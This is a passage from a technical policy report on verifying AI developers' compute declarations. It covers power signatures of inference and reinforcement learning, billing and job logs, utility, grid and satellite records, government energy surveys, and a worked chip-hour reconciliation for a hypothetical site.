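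Honest operators could also exceed that limit. Customers in other time zones raise overnight demand, and some developers discount requests from customers who will wait hours for an answer. An operator with several sites can send a constant stream of requests to one and let the others handle the daily swings in demand. The verifier would therefore do better to apply the test to all of a developer's sites together. It could also concentrate its checks of customer records on the quiet hours, when a developer could relabel the most research as customer serving.

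### Response times, batch sizes and lengths

An overnight evaluation only has to finish by morning, so research can process more requests at once than a service with customers waiting for answers. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches slow each answer but can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

Chips draw more power as batch size grows, until the draw levels off. Research jobs have no tight time limit and can run in large batches, so a research chip-hour could use more energy than a customer chip-hour, but probably only when customer traffic is light. A busy customer service could look the same as a research batch, and customers' own batch jobs have no tight time limit either. A site meter would show the difference only in average power, and a change in traffic could have the same effect.

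The lengths of prompts and answers matter too, because processing a prompt tends to draw more power than generating an answer. The requests that Nixon and colleagues recorded averaged about 5,850 tokens of input and 410 of output. RL sampling is usually the opposite, with long answers to fairly short problems.

But customers' requests vary just as widely. On the same platform, a model that customers used heavily for coding and agents had long inputs and short outputs, while a reasoning model produced much longer answers relative to its inputs. Xiang and colleagues found that average input length could also vary by a factor of 1.63 between periods of a day, and average output length by a factor of 1.46. A change in average power could therefore come from changes in customers' requests alone.

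Lengths are more useful if the operator declares how many tokens it generated as well as its chip-hours. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on one B200 in two ways:

| | Conversation | Solving problems with written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch (J) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
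| Energy per answer (J) | 95 | 2,192 |

The longer answers use more memory, which limits how many the chip can process together. At these rates, a trillion tokens of conversation would use about 42 megawatt-hours, while a trillion of problem-solving would use 87. An operator that declared RL samples as customer conversations would therefore report too few tokens for the energy used, or too little energy for the tokens. But it could avoid the mismatch by declaring the samples as customers' reasoning requests, which also produce long answers.

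### Alternation in reinforcement learning

RL has the most distinctive schedule of any common research job. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step into three phases: generating answers, evaluating them and updating the model. Longer answers take longer to generate, and those from Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768. At 50 tokens a second, an average answer would take more than three minutes and the longest about eleven.

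An RL cycle can therefore last for minutes. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues developed looks for cycles of about a second and would miss it, but a meter that takes a reading every few seconds could record it. Whether there is a clear cycle depends on how the developer arranges the work. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) tested three arrangements on up to 80 GPUs.

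| Arrangement | How the work proceeds | Likely pattern at a meter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chips, taking turns | The same chips generate answers, then update the model | All chips change phase together, but the phases may draw similar power |
| Separate groups, taking turns | One group generates while the other waits, then they swap | Each group rises and falls at different times, so the changes partly cancel |
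| Separate groups, overlapping | One group generates while the other trains on earlier answers | Little alternation if both groups stay busy |

The last column is inferred from the schedules, since Sharma and colleagues measured GPU energy, not power at a site meter. Newer software could blur the pattern further. *CTRL* (2026) presents a method for generating answers and training on the same GPUs at the same time.

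Ai2 overlapped work when training Olmo 3, but the chips that updated the model still spent about 75 percent of their time waiting for new answers. For the larger reasoning model, these chips averaged about 210 watts. If they drew 100 watts while waiting, they must have drawn about 540 watts while working, a swing of about 440 watts per chip.

Suppose one such job ran on 7,000 of the example site's chips, with 2,000 of them updating the model, the same proportion as in Olmo 3. The site's power would swing by about 880 kilowatts. If the same chips ran 100 independent jobs, the combined swing would typically be about 88 kilowatts, or 1 percent of the site's power. Ordinary variation in customer serving could be just as large. A site meter might therefore detect one very large RL job but not a hundred small ones.

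Saving energy can also change the power pattern. Sharma and colleagues built software that adjusts the chips' clock speeds during RL and cuts their energy per token by up to 16.9 percent. In all four tests with overlapping work, it slowed only the chips that update the model. These chips then work longer at lower power and wait less, which reduces the difference between their working and waiting power. In some of the other tests, it slowed waiting chips, which increases that difference.

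Detecting the updates wouldn't show what the other chips were doing. An operator could declare the update chips as research and falsely declare the answer-generating chips as customer serving. In the RL run for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, this would misreport 71 percent of the chip-hours and 88 percent of the energy.

The answer-generating chips need the model's new parameters after each update, whereas a customer service usually keeps the same model for much longer. In one of the setups that Sharma and colleagues tested, these chips all pause in the middle of their answers, load the parameters, reprocess the text so far and continue. Across a large job, this might be visible as a brief drop in power followed by a burst of processing, but nobody has measured it at a site meter. Network records might show the updates more clearly, because the system must send the new parameters to every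 copy of the model each time, and a model with 32 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 64 gigabytes.

### Experiments starting and stopping

Research jobs often start and finish abruptly. An experiment that starts on 2,000 idle chips would raise the example site's power draw by about 1.5 megawatts within minutes. The meter would show a step that large, but hundreds of small experiments starting at different times would add up to a fairly smooth total.

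Customer demand also comes in bursts. Xiang and colleagues traced most of the bursts at Alibaba to a few large clients, and think some came from programs submitting many requests at once. Operators also move customers between sites and restart servers after failures. A step in power can show that a job log is incomplete if no logged job started at that time, but not who the missing job was for.

Bulk evaluation may have a regular cycle that sets off a training detector. But Kimpson and colleagues expect that other batch jobs could also set it off, as could a group of servers that only process prompts, so an alarm wouldn't distinguish research from customer serving.

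### The missing experiment

No published study has tested whether power readings can distinguish research inference from customer inference. The training-detection studies treat all inference as a single class. The large datasets of customer traffic record requests but not power. The RL studies measured power but did not compare it with the power used by customer traffic on the same chips.

A useful experiment would run one model on one set of chips, first replaying real customer requests and then running evaluations, research agents and RL sampling. It would need to measure power at the server, rack and site, and repeat the test over many days. Kimpson's monitor showed that ordinary token generation can look unusual from one day to the next, and these day-to-day differences could easily be larger than differences between users.

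Even if research use looks different from customer serving, a dishonest operator might be able to hide the difference. Disguising training is inefficient because it disrupts the calculation, but disguising research inference could take almost no extra resources, since the operator can send research requests through the customer system and mix them with customer requests. Copying the daily cycle of customer demand would waste more capacity, because some chips would have to sit idle at night, but an operator can avoid this by claiming to have overnight batch customers.

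### Traffic, billing and job records

The verifier therefore needs records of who requested the work. Serving systems already collect much of this information. For each request, the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied logged the user, model, server, start and finish times, and number of tokens read and generated. The verifier could use such logs to estimate how much chip time each customer's requests needed, but this takes some care because a chip handles many requests at once and reuses stored results for repeated text.

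*SMetric* (2026) examines two clusters, each with at least thousands of accelerators, that serve only customers of a commercial coding agent. The logs record whether a person or an agent triggered each request, but an agent's request isn't necessarily research. An AI developer's own research agents could produce the same sequence of long prompts and short answers, so the account holder's identity is more useful than the kind of request for distinguishing research from customer serving.

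The operator controls these logs and could record its research as use by invented customers. To check, the verifier could choose accounts at random and ask their owners to confirm how much they used. It could also check all very large accounts. Most models on Nixon and colleagues' platform get the majority of their traffic from relatively few users, so a modest number of checks might cover much of the computing.

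Billing records are harder to fake because they should match payments from outside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the same half-year at $16.3 billion, and auditors can compare such a figure with bank records. However, revenue is only a rough measure of chip-hours because prices differ between models and free users pay nothing. A company could therefore easily hide research by recording it as free use.

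Job logs can settle some cases. If they show that a server was running a model no customer could use yet, its work was not customer serving. The verifier would have to confirm which model was on the server and allow for outside testers with early access. Staff could also say what a cluster was used for, and Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim.

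Relabelling even a modest amount of research would leave a large gap in these records. In the earlier example, the operator relabelled 0.3 million chip-hours of research as serving. If the chips were B200s running Qwen 3 32B for conversation at about 800 watts each, they would have generated roughly 5.7 trillion tokens, more than twice what Nixon and colleagues' platform generated for all its customers in a year. To cover the gap, the operator would need to log about 9 billion answers to customers who never asked for them, and show either matching payments or an implausible number of free users.

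## What grid and utility records can add

Records about a site's electricity come from outside organizations, whereas customer accounts and job logs come from the data-center operator, even if the verifier can later check them against payments or interviews. The utility meters electricity for billing, the grid operator monitors large loads to keep supply and demand in balance, and public agencies license the generators. These organizations keep records for their own purposes, and none of the records covers everything a verifier would want to know.

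The table describes typical practice in the United States.

| Record | Holder | Time resolution | Coverage | Who may see it | Misstatement it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | Utility and its customer | One month, plus the highest short-term demand | All electricity through the utility's meter | The customer, the utility and its regulator; others with consent or a court order | A false total, or too few declared chips |
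| Interval readings | Utility | 15 minutes to an hour | The same electricity | The same parties | Work during hours declared idle |
| Grid measurements | Grid operator or owner of the lines | Seconds or less | A line or substation, sometimes with several customers | Mostly the grid companies and their regulators | A load that nobody has declared |
| Connection agreement | Utility and its customer | Written once, often with yearly steps | The most power the site may draw | Regulators; sometimes the public, with parts removed | A site declared much smaller than it is |
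| Generator permit | Air-quality agency | Written once, often with yearly reports | Number, type and size of generators | The public | Generators left out of the declaration |
| Gas deliveries | Gas utility or pipeline company | A day or a month | Fuel delivered to the site | The same parties as for electricity bills; many pipeline schedules are public | Undeclared use of gas generators |

### Bills and meter readings

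A large customer's monthly bill usually shows the energy used that month and the peak, which is the highest average power over any 15- or 30-minute interval. Utilities charge separately for the peak because they have to build enough equipment to supply it. A verifier can use the peak to check the number of chips. At the example site, 10,000 accelerators drawing 0.99 kilowatts each would take the site to about 10.9 megawatts with all of them running, at a PUE of 1.10. If the operator had declared only 8,000, those would account for 8.7 megawatts, or 9.5 on a hot afternoon with a PUE of 1.20. A low peak is weaker evidence, because an operator can avoid running all its chips at once.

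Interval readings show when the electricity was used. Suppose an operator adds 2,000 accelerators on the 5th of the month and declares that they started work on the 20th. In those 15 days they could use about 780 megawatt-hours, including cooling. That is 14 percent of the example site's monthly total of 5.5 gigawatt-hours. If only the monthly bill were available, the operator could claim that its older chips had been unusually busy. The interval readings would show a rise of about 2.2 megawatts on the 5th, which is harder to explain.

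Grid operators measure power much more often. Their control systems typically read it at a substation every few seconds, and some substations also have phasor measurement units, which report 30 or 60 times a second. Only these units are fast enough for the training detector described earlier, which needs two readings a second. A large AI campus often has its own substation, where the grid operator's instruments may already record what the detector needs. A smaller site shares a substation with other customers, whose loads would be mixed into the signal.

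Public grid data are far too coarse to check a data center's declared compute. The US Energy Information Administration describes ten surveys of the power industry (EIA, 2025), and the only daily one collects hourly demand for whole grid regions. Demand in PJM, the grid region covering much of the eastern United States, is often around 100,000 megawatts. Even the New Carlisle campus, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing power, would add only about 1 percent, and ordinary weather changes regional demand by more than that.

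EIA's monthly figures for each utility's sales can reveal more, especially when the utility is small. A campus that uses 500 gigawatt-hours a month would make up most of a small rural utility's sales but would be hard to notice in a big-city utility's. The utility reports the figures, so the AI developer can't change them, but they divide customers only into broad groups such as commercial and industrial.

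### Connection agreements and permits

Before a large site can draw power, its operator signs an agreement with the utility that sets the site's maximum draw and often a schedule for raising that limit. An operator that declared a 10-megawatt site but had reserved 100 megawatts would have to explain the difference. There could easily be an innocent explanation, because developers reserve capacity years ahead and sometimes never use it.

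Much of the capacity in utilities' files doesn't correspond to any running chips. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes large-customer electricity tariffs meant to weed out speculative projects. The US Department of Energy also wants to know which projects are real, so that the right customers pay for new power plants. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department called for a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". A verifier could use such records to find sites that have begun operating without a declaration.

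These tariffs also make dollar amounts a poor substitute for meter readings. Under rules the utility AEP Ohio introduced in 2025, large new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. A site that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85, so an estimate based on its payment would be more than twice its real demand.

Copies of generator permits are easier to obtain. In the United States, air-quality agencies publish them, usually with the number of generators, their capacity and limits on their use. Nearly every large data center has diesel generators for power failures, and the operator buys enough to power the whole site. Forty generators of 3 megawatts each suggest a site of about 100 megawatts, if a sixth of them are spares. The permit therefore gives an independent estimate of the site's size even if the generators never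 run, but it doesn't show how full the building is.

### Power that does not come through the utility's meter

A utility can only record the electricity it supplies. The full balance for a site over a month is

E<sub>site</sub> = E<sub>grid</sub> + E<sub>gen</sub> − E<sub>export</sub> − ΔS

where E<sub>grid</sub> is electricity from the grid, E<sub>gen</sub> is on-site generation, E<sub>export</sub> is electricity sent back to the grid, and ΔS is the increase in the energy stored in batteries. The utility's meter covers the first and third terms.

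On-site generation is the largest gap in utility records. A 2-megawatt gas or diesel generator fits in a shipping container. Running all month, it would produce 1.44 gigawatt-hours, enough to run and cool about 1,800 more accelerators at the example site without changing the utility's records. A diesel generator would leave other traces, such as fuel deliveries, since it would burn roughly 370,000 liters in the month, about a dozen tanker loads.

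An honest operator can look dishonest for the same reason. If the example site got a quarter of its electricity from its own turbines and the verifier looked only at the utility bill, the declared work would seem to need more energy than the site used. The verifier might then conclude that the operator had invented customer hours.

On-site generation is no longer rare. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of at least 46 data centers taking this approach, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. Most of that capacity can't be running yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives total US data-center consumption in 2023 as about 176 terawatt-hours, an average of 20 gigawatts. The 56 gigawatts are better read as a measure of what developers are planning and building.

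In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office. If a company buys power from a new plant elsewhere on the grid, the utility's meter still records the data center's use, but power from a plant built on the site may bypass that meter.

Gas supply records can fill part of the gap. Operators of interstate gas pipelines in the US must publish daily the volumes scheduled at each delivery point, so anyone can track the gas scheduled for a power plant that connects directly to one of these pipelines. But a data center that buys from a local gas utility has the same privacy as other gas customers.

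Fuel is a less exact measure than electricity, however, because generators differ in efficiency. If the example site ran entirely on gas and burned fuel with a heat content of 16.2 gigawatt-hours in a month, it would generate 5.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 34 percent efficiency, which is typical of a simple turbine, and 6.5 at 40 percent. After allowing for cooling, the difference is enough for nearly 900,000 busy chip-hours at one kilowatt-hour each. A sealed electricity meter on each generator's output would remove this uncertainty and cost little compared with the generator.

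Building a data center beside an existing power plant creates a similar gap between what the plant generates and what it delivers to the grid. The plant's owner reports fuel use and generation to EIA, and the grid operator measures deliveries. If the plant generates 700 gigawatt-hours in a month and delivers 500, the data center may have used most of the remaining 200. This comparison requires the plant to report to EIA. EIA's power-plant surveys have traditionally covered plants of at least 1 megawatt with a grid connection, and a plant built solely to run an isolated data center may not be connected to the grid.

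Batteries distort monthly electricity totals much less than interval readings. A 40-megawatt-hour battery could run the example site for several hours and make its interval readings misleading for an afternoon. Even if the battery began the month full and ended it empty, it would have supplied only 0.7 percent of the month's electricity.

When several tenants share one connection, the utility has one account, usually the landlord's, and its readings can't show which tenant used the power. The opposite arrangement, where one operator has several accounts at a campus, is easier to miss. The accounts may be under subsidiaries' names, and the operator could give the verifier the bills for all but one. A verifier should therefore start with a map of every cable and gas pipe entering the site and match each one to an account.

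### What governments collect

No US agency yet has a full set of measured electricity figures for data centers, and the national estimates come from models. Smith and colleagues, whose work is the standard source, calculate electricity use from shipments of computing equipment, the power each device is likely to draw, and simulations of cooling. They project that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Such estimates are useful for planning power plants, but using them to check declared chip-hours would be nearly circular, because they already assume how many chips there are and how heavily they are used.

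*Information is Power*, a June 2026 paper from the advocacy group ARI, notes that without measured data, published estimates of the energy used to answer one question to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. ARI wants Congress to make detailed reporting of data-center electricity mandatory.

In March 2026, EIA began collecting the data itself through three voluntary pilot surveys, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one of its data centers. The next month, in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed the survey topics, including annual electricity use, PUE, servers and on-site generation. Each site would get only some of the questions, to limit the work for companies. The agency planned a second round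 in at least three more states by the end of September, and then a mandatory national survey.

On November 27, 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of data-center energy use, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centers with at least 1 megawatt of designed computing capacity. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking around nine hours, and plans to start in 2027 with 2026 data. The public can comment until January 26, 2027. The notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

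According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, the definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. That should make it harder for an operator to stay below the threshold by dividing a site into small buildings.

One megawatt is a low threshold for electricity statistics, but an operator could still train a model large enough to trigger extra duties under EU rules at a site too small for the survey. One megawatt can power about 1,000 busy H100 accelerators. At half their peak rate, they would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for those duties, in under eight months.

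The survey would rely on the operators' own answers, so it would not be independent evidence of what they used. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, adds an independent source. The law is mainly about permits and grid costs, but *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it would also require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. 商傳媒 describes this as a change to Form 861, the annual EIA survey that utilities already complete.

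Utility totals could reveal missing declarations across an area. If a utility sold 900 gigawatt-hours to data centers in a year and the declared sites accounted for 700, the verifier could ask who used the other 200. That electricity might have nothing to do with AI, because the law also covers Bitcoin mining and other computing, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). In an area with only one data center, the utility's total would in effect be that site's annual consumption, unless EIA withheld it.

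Large sites will also appear in records that grid operators keep for reliability. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have approved a register of customers in PJM with loads of 50 megawatts or more, and that utilities must report to it. The organization that writes North America's grid reliability rules has proposed a standard for computing sites of the same size on high-voltage lines. Fifty megawatts would power about 33,000 accelerators at the 1.5 kilowatts of site power per chip found at xAI's Colossus. The example site is far too small to be covered by the register or the proposed standard.

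Under rules the EU adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power report to a European database once a year, unless they serve only defense or civil protection. They report the electricity used by the whole site and by the computing equipment separately, which is enough to calculate each site's PUE. The public sees totals by country. The operators supply the figures themselves, and annual figures don't show how cooling differs between summer and winter.

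China collects energy data from large users of all kinds. Its energy conservation law requires companies to report their energy use if they consume the equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year, and lets authorities add users above 5,000 tonnes. Counted by heat content, 10,000 tonnes is about 81 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so the example site, at 66 gigawatt-hours a year, would have to report only if the authorities chose it. China has also built an online system that sends large users' energy readings to provincial and national platforms. This system could give officials much more timely data than a yearly form, but foreign verifiers can't see the readings for individual sites.

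| Collection | Who supplies the figures | Smallest site | How often | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data-center survey (proposed) | Operator | 1 MW of computing | Yearly | National statistics |
| US utility survey (change required by new law) | Utility | Depends on how EIA writes the form | Yearly | Probably totals for each utility |
| PJM register | Utility | 50 MW | Not a record of energy use | Unclear |
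| EU database | Operator | 500 kW of computing | Yearly | Totals by country |
| China's reports by large energy users | Operator, partly through online meters | About 81 GWh a year, or half that if chosen | Yearly, with online readings in between | No figures for individual sites |

Senators who wrote to EIA in March 2026 wanted more detail than any of these provide. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office, they asked for hourly, annual and peak consumption and the prices that large users pay. Hourly figures would show the daily cycle of demand and the dates when large groups of chips started running.

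### Estimates from satellite images

Satellites can observe a site without permission from its operator or government. Epoch AI's estimates for large AI campuses draw partly on satellite images. Cooling units, which usually stand on the roof or beside the building, are the most useful things to count because together they must be able to remove about as much heat as the site uses in electricity.

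Suppose an image shows 60 cooling units of a recognizable model, each able to remove 1.8 megawatts of heat. Together they could remove 108 megawatts, but if a sixth of them are spares, the site was built for 90. The uncertainty is much larger when the model is unknown, because the analyst then has to estimate capacity from the size and number of the fans. Two units that look the same from above can differ in capacity by a factor of two because their fans turn at different speeds.

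Even a perfect count of cooling equipment gives only the cooling capacity, which is an upper limit on the power used. A half-empty building looks the same as a full one in images. At a campus the size of New Carlisle, a 20 percent error would be about 207 megawatts, enough for 138,000 accelerators at Colossus's power per accelerator. Images are therefore much better for finding an undeclared building than for checking the hours declared for a known one.

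Thermal images measure surface temperature, which can show whether equipment is running. A site that releases 100 megawatts over 10 hectares gives off 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as full sunlight delivers. But most of this heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, and only a small part as infrared radiation that a satellite can detect. The thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites, whose images are free, resolve details of about 100 meters and pass over a site roughly every eight days. Clouds, wind and sun-warmed roofs affect the reading. A change between months might show that a hall has started up, but converting the temperature into megawatts would be very unreliable.

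Different records can give different figures for the same data center, as they do for Colossus in Memphis. Pilz and colleagues put the power needed for its 200,000 chips at about 300 megawatts in March 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the local utility, had approved 150 megawatts from the grid. A verifier with only the utility's records would have seen at most half of the power the chips needed.

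Gas turbines supplied much of the difference. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that opposed them, released aerial photographs of 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The city's mayor said only 15 were in use. Thermal images taken from an aircraft in April 2025 then showed heat from at least 33. If those 33 ran at half to full power, they produced roughly 200 to 400 megawatts, a range that includes the chip-based estimate.

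The thermal images showed that a statement about how many machines were running was false. Such images are good for checking counts, but they couldn't have shown whether the site used 250 megawatts or 350. The permit file was even less help at the time, because xAI had been running turbines since 2024 without an air permit, on the view that temporary units didn't need one. The county didn't issue a permit until July 2025, when it approved 15 turbines.

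### Who may see the records

Utilities generally treat a customer's consumption as confidential. When they publish totals, many follow a rule that no total may include fewer than 15 customers or any customer responsible for more than 15 percent of it. A large AI site would almost always exceed the 15 percent limit. Companies have commercial reasons to want this protection, since competitors could tell from hourly readings when a new cluster started and how heavily the company used it. The Institute for Energy Research, citing *Wired*, notes that most details of data centers' energy use count as proprietary business information.

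Government surveys may be even harder to use. EIA plans to protect the answers to its data-center survey under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. Without the respondent's consent, that law bars agencies from using the answers for anything except statistics, and it makes disclosure a crime. A regulator checking a declaration couldn't ask EIA what the company had reported, so a company could give the two agencies different figures without either noticing. The published statistics would still help, for example by showing the normal PUE for a type of site.

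Consent is the simplest way around these limits. Utilities already let customers authorize other companies to receive their interval readings, mostly for energy-saving services. A law on AI declarations could require operators to give the verifier the same authorization for every account at a site. The utility would then send the readings directly to the verifier, so the operator could not edit them. To protect trade secrets, the utility could send monthly totals and share hourly data only when the totals didn't match the operator's declaration.

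Utility records vary in how independent they are of the operator. A utility has little reason to falsify a bill, since underreporting would cost it money, but an AI campus may be its largest customer, which could give the operator influence over it. If the operator owns the generators or the local distribution lines, some of the utility records are its own. A second meter, owned by the transmission company at the other end of the supply line, provides a check because the two readings must match after a small allowance for line losses.

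This check fails when the declaration comes from a state that controls the grid. State Grid, which China's central government owns, supplies electricity to most of the country's consumers. If the government wanted to hide a training project, it could order the utility to change the site's bills and substation readings together. Even a government with private utilities could try to do the same through secrecy laws.

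National statistics wouldn't reveal a change at one data center. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a 1-gigawatt data center running continuously would use 8.8, less than a tenth of a percent. Under an international agreement, the verifier would need its own sealed meters on the supply lines and generators of declared sites, with inspectors allowed to test them. Satellite images could help the verifier look for cables, turbines or buildings that the meters didn't cover.

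## A reconciliation worked through for one site

Suppose an operator has 50,000 accelerators at one hypothetical site and submits a declaration for a 30-day month. The site's power figures and error ranges are assumptions. The chips could have supplied 36 million chip-hours that month. The operator declares that they were busy for 27 million, with 19 million spent on serving customers and 8 million on research. Customer serving therefore made up 70.4 percent of the declared busy hours, just above a 70 percent minimum.

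Each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts when busy and 0.3 when idle, including its share of the server. The busy figure is higher than the roughly 1 kilowatt per chip measured on H100 servers during language-model training, because a site this large would probably hold newer chips. The PUE is 1.15.

| Item | Calculation | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy chips | 27 million hours × 1.3 kW | 35.1 |
| Idle chips | 9 million hours × 0.3 kW | 2.7 |
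| All computing equipment | Sum of the two | 37.8 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 15 percent of 37.8 | 5.7 |
| Expected at the site meter | 37.8 × 1.15 | 43.5 |

The site meter also reads 43.5 gigawatt-hours, so the residual is zero. But other totals could have produced the same reading, and the verifier needs to know how far from 27 million they could be.

### How far the estimate moves

To find out, the verifier puts the metered energy into the chip-hour equation and changes one input at a time.

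| Input | Assumed value | Range tried | Inferred busy chip-hours (million) | Change from 27 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy draw | 1.3 kW | 1.17 to 1.43 kW | 31.0 to 23.9 | +4.0 to −3.1 |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.12 to 1.18 | 28.0 to 26.0 | +1.0 to −1.0 |
| Idle draw | 0.3 kW | 0.25 to 0.35 kW | 27.4 to 26.5 | +0.4 to −0.5 |
| Metered energy | 43.5 GWh | 0.8 percent either way | 27.3 to 26.7 | ±0.3 |

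The chips' power draw when busy matters most by far. If they drew 1.17 kilowatts, the same electricity would have powered 31 million busy hours, and the operator would have left 4 million of them out of its declaration. That equals about 5,600 chips running all month. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100 running at half its peak rate, the undeclared hours would allow about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, not far below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

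Assuming a 10 percent error in busy draw is not pessimistic, since even the formula Newkirk and colleagues fitted to H100 servers had a slightly larger average error.

If the four errors are independent, the verifier can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined error is 4.2 million hours upward and 3.3 million downward, so the true total could be anywhere from 23.7 to 31.2 million. If all four inputs were wrong in the same direction, the range would widen to between 22.2 and 32.7 million.

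This is a serious problem for a rule about customer share. If the operator had left out 4.2 million hours of research, customers would have received 61 percent of the busy hours instead of 70 percent.

### Better meters and a calibration on site

Metering the computing equipment directly would remove the PUE from the calculation, but on its own it would reduce the upward error only from 4.2 to 4.1 million hours. Measuring the busy draw on site to within 3 percent would reduce the error to 1.6 million hours, even if the verifier still relied on the site meter and an estimated PUE.

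With both improvements, the uncertainty in busy draw leaves an error of about 1 million chip-hours. The smaller errors raise the combined error to 1.2 million, equivalent to about 1,700 chips running all month. The true total then lies between 25.8 and 28.2 million chip-hours.

To calibrate the busy draw, the verifier could meter randomly chosen racks while they run the site's usual jobs. It would need to know what those jobs are, and could find out through the temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The calibration holds only while the mix of jobs stays similar. If small experiments replaced half of the large training jobs the next month, the average draw could easily change by more than 3 percent.

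Idle draw needs measuring on site too. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the operator can change its overhead power during the period being checked, so measuring it elsewhere shows how much it can vary but does not narrow the range for this site.

All these ranges account only for honest errors. An operator that wanted to cheat could lower the busy draw to 1.1 kilowatts after the calibration. The same energy would then cover 33.8 million busy hours, with somewhat less work done in each. The worst-case measure β, which Kimpson and colleagues calculated for a single A100, allows for this kind of cheating and is much less favorable to the verifier.

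### Counting the chips

A chip inventory sets a limit that does not depend on any power figure. The 50,000 listed chips can supply at most 36 million chip-hours, so undeclared work on them cannot exceed the 9 million chip-hours that the operator declared idle.

The operator could tighten this limit by switching some chips off. Scher and Thiergart note that a verifier can confirm a shutdown fairly easily from power draw and knowledge of the backup generators. If 8,000 of the chips had no power all month, the other 42,000 could supply at most 30.2 million hours, so at most 3.2 million could be undeclared. An operator that needs spare chips for busy afternoons might not agree to this.

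Inspectors have to check the inventory itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how they could do so for chips sold abroad under US export controls. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records and test whether the equipment works. The test matters because labels are easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers.

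A power meter is a good defense against that trick. If 2,000 of the site's chips were replicas that the operator declared busy all month, the computing equipment's reading would be about 1.9 gigawatt-hours lower than the declaration implies, which is more than the error range allows. If the operator declared them idle, the gap would be only 0.4 gigawatt-hours, too little to notice in the total, but rack meters would still show racks that drew no power.

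A sample drawn from the operator's list cannot include unlisted chips, so inspectors must also choose racks on the floor and check that their chips are on the list. Unlisted chips are easier to detect by their power use, though. An hour of hidden work on one raises electricity use 1.3 kilowatt-hours above the expected total, compared with 1.0 for a listed chip, because the verifier has already allowed 0.3 for the listed chip's idling.

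Ordinary repairs hardly affect the count. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the invented site would replace about 19 chips a month.

### Job logs and bills

To test whether customers really received 19 million of the 27 million busy hours, the verifier needs records of who used the chips.

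Avellar and Grunewald propose cloud-company audits that could be adapted for this purpose. The company would add up each customer's jobs from its allocation logs, then compare the total with the accelerator-hours it billed. The audit would use power readings only when there is no better measurement of how intensively a customer used the chips.

Suppose that customers at the invented site rented chips directly for 11 million of the declared hours, and that the other 8 million went to answering requests to the operator's own models, which customers pay for by the token.

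The invoices for rented chips show 12.5 million hours. That is consistent with the declaration, since customers often pay for reserved chips that they leave idle. Invoices for 10 million hours would have been inconsistent with it, because they would have covered fewer hours than were declared.

For the other 8 million hours, the verifier has to convert tokens into chip time. Suppose that metered test runs produce 2 million tokens per busy chip-hour at normal traffic. The declared hours should then have produced 16 trillion tokens, but the invoices cover only 12 trillion, which leaves 2 million chip-hours that no customer paid for. If those hours were really used for research, customers received 63 percent of the busy hours, and the site would have used the same amount of energy either way.

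The operator might have a good explanation, such as free users or quiet nights when each chip handled few requests. It should be able to support this with traffic records for the hours in question.

An operator could also create its own customers by renting chips to a company it secretly controls. Export officials face a similar problem with front companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking who owns large buyers and whether their business fits the computing they use. They consider the business check weak on its own, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company with a plausible reason to need the chips. They also acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on documents that companies could falsify.

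### Re-running a sample of the work

Bills and logs can list work that never took place. The verifier can test for this by re-running a random sample of the declared work. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the stretch between two neighboring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. For inference, the verifier would re-run randomly chosen prompts.

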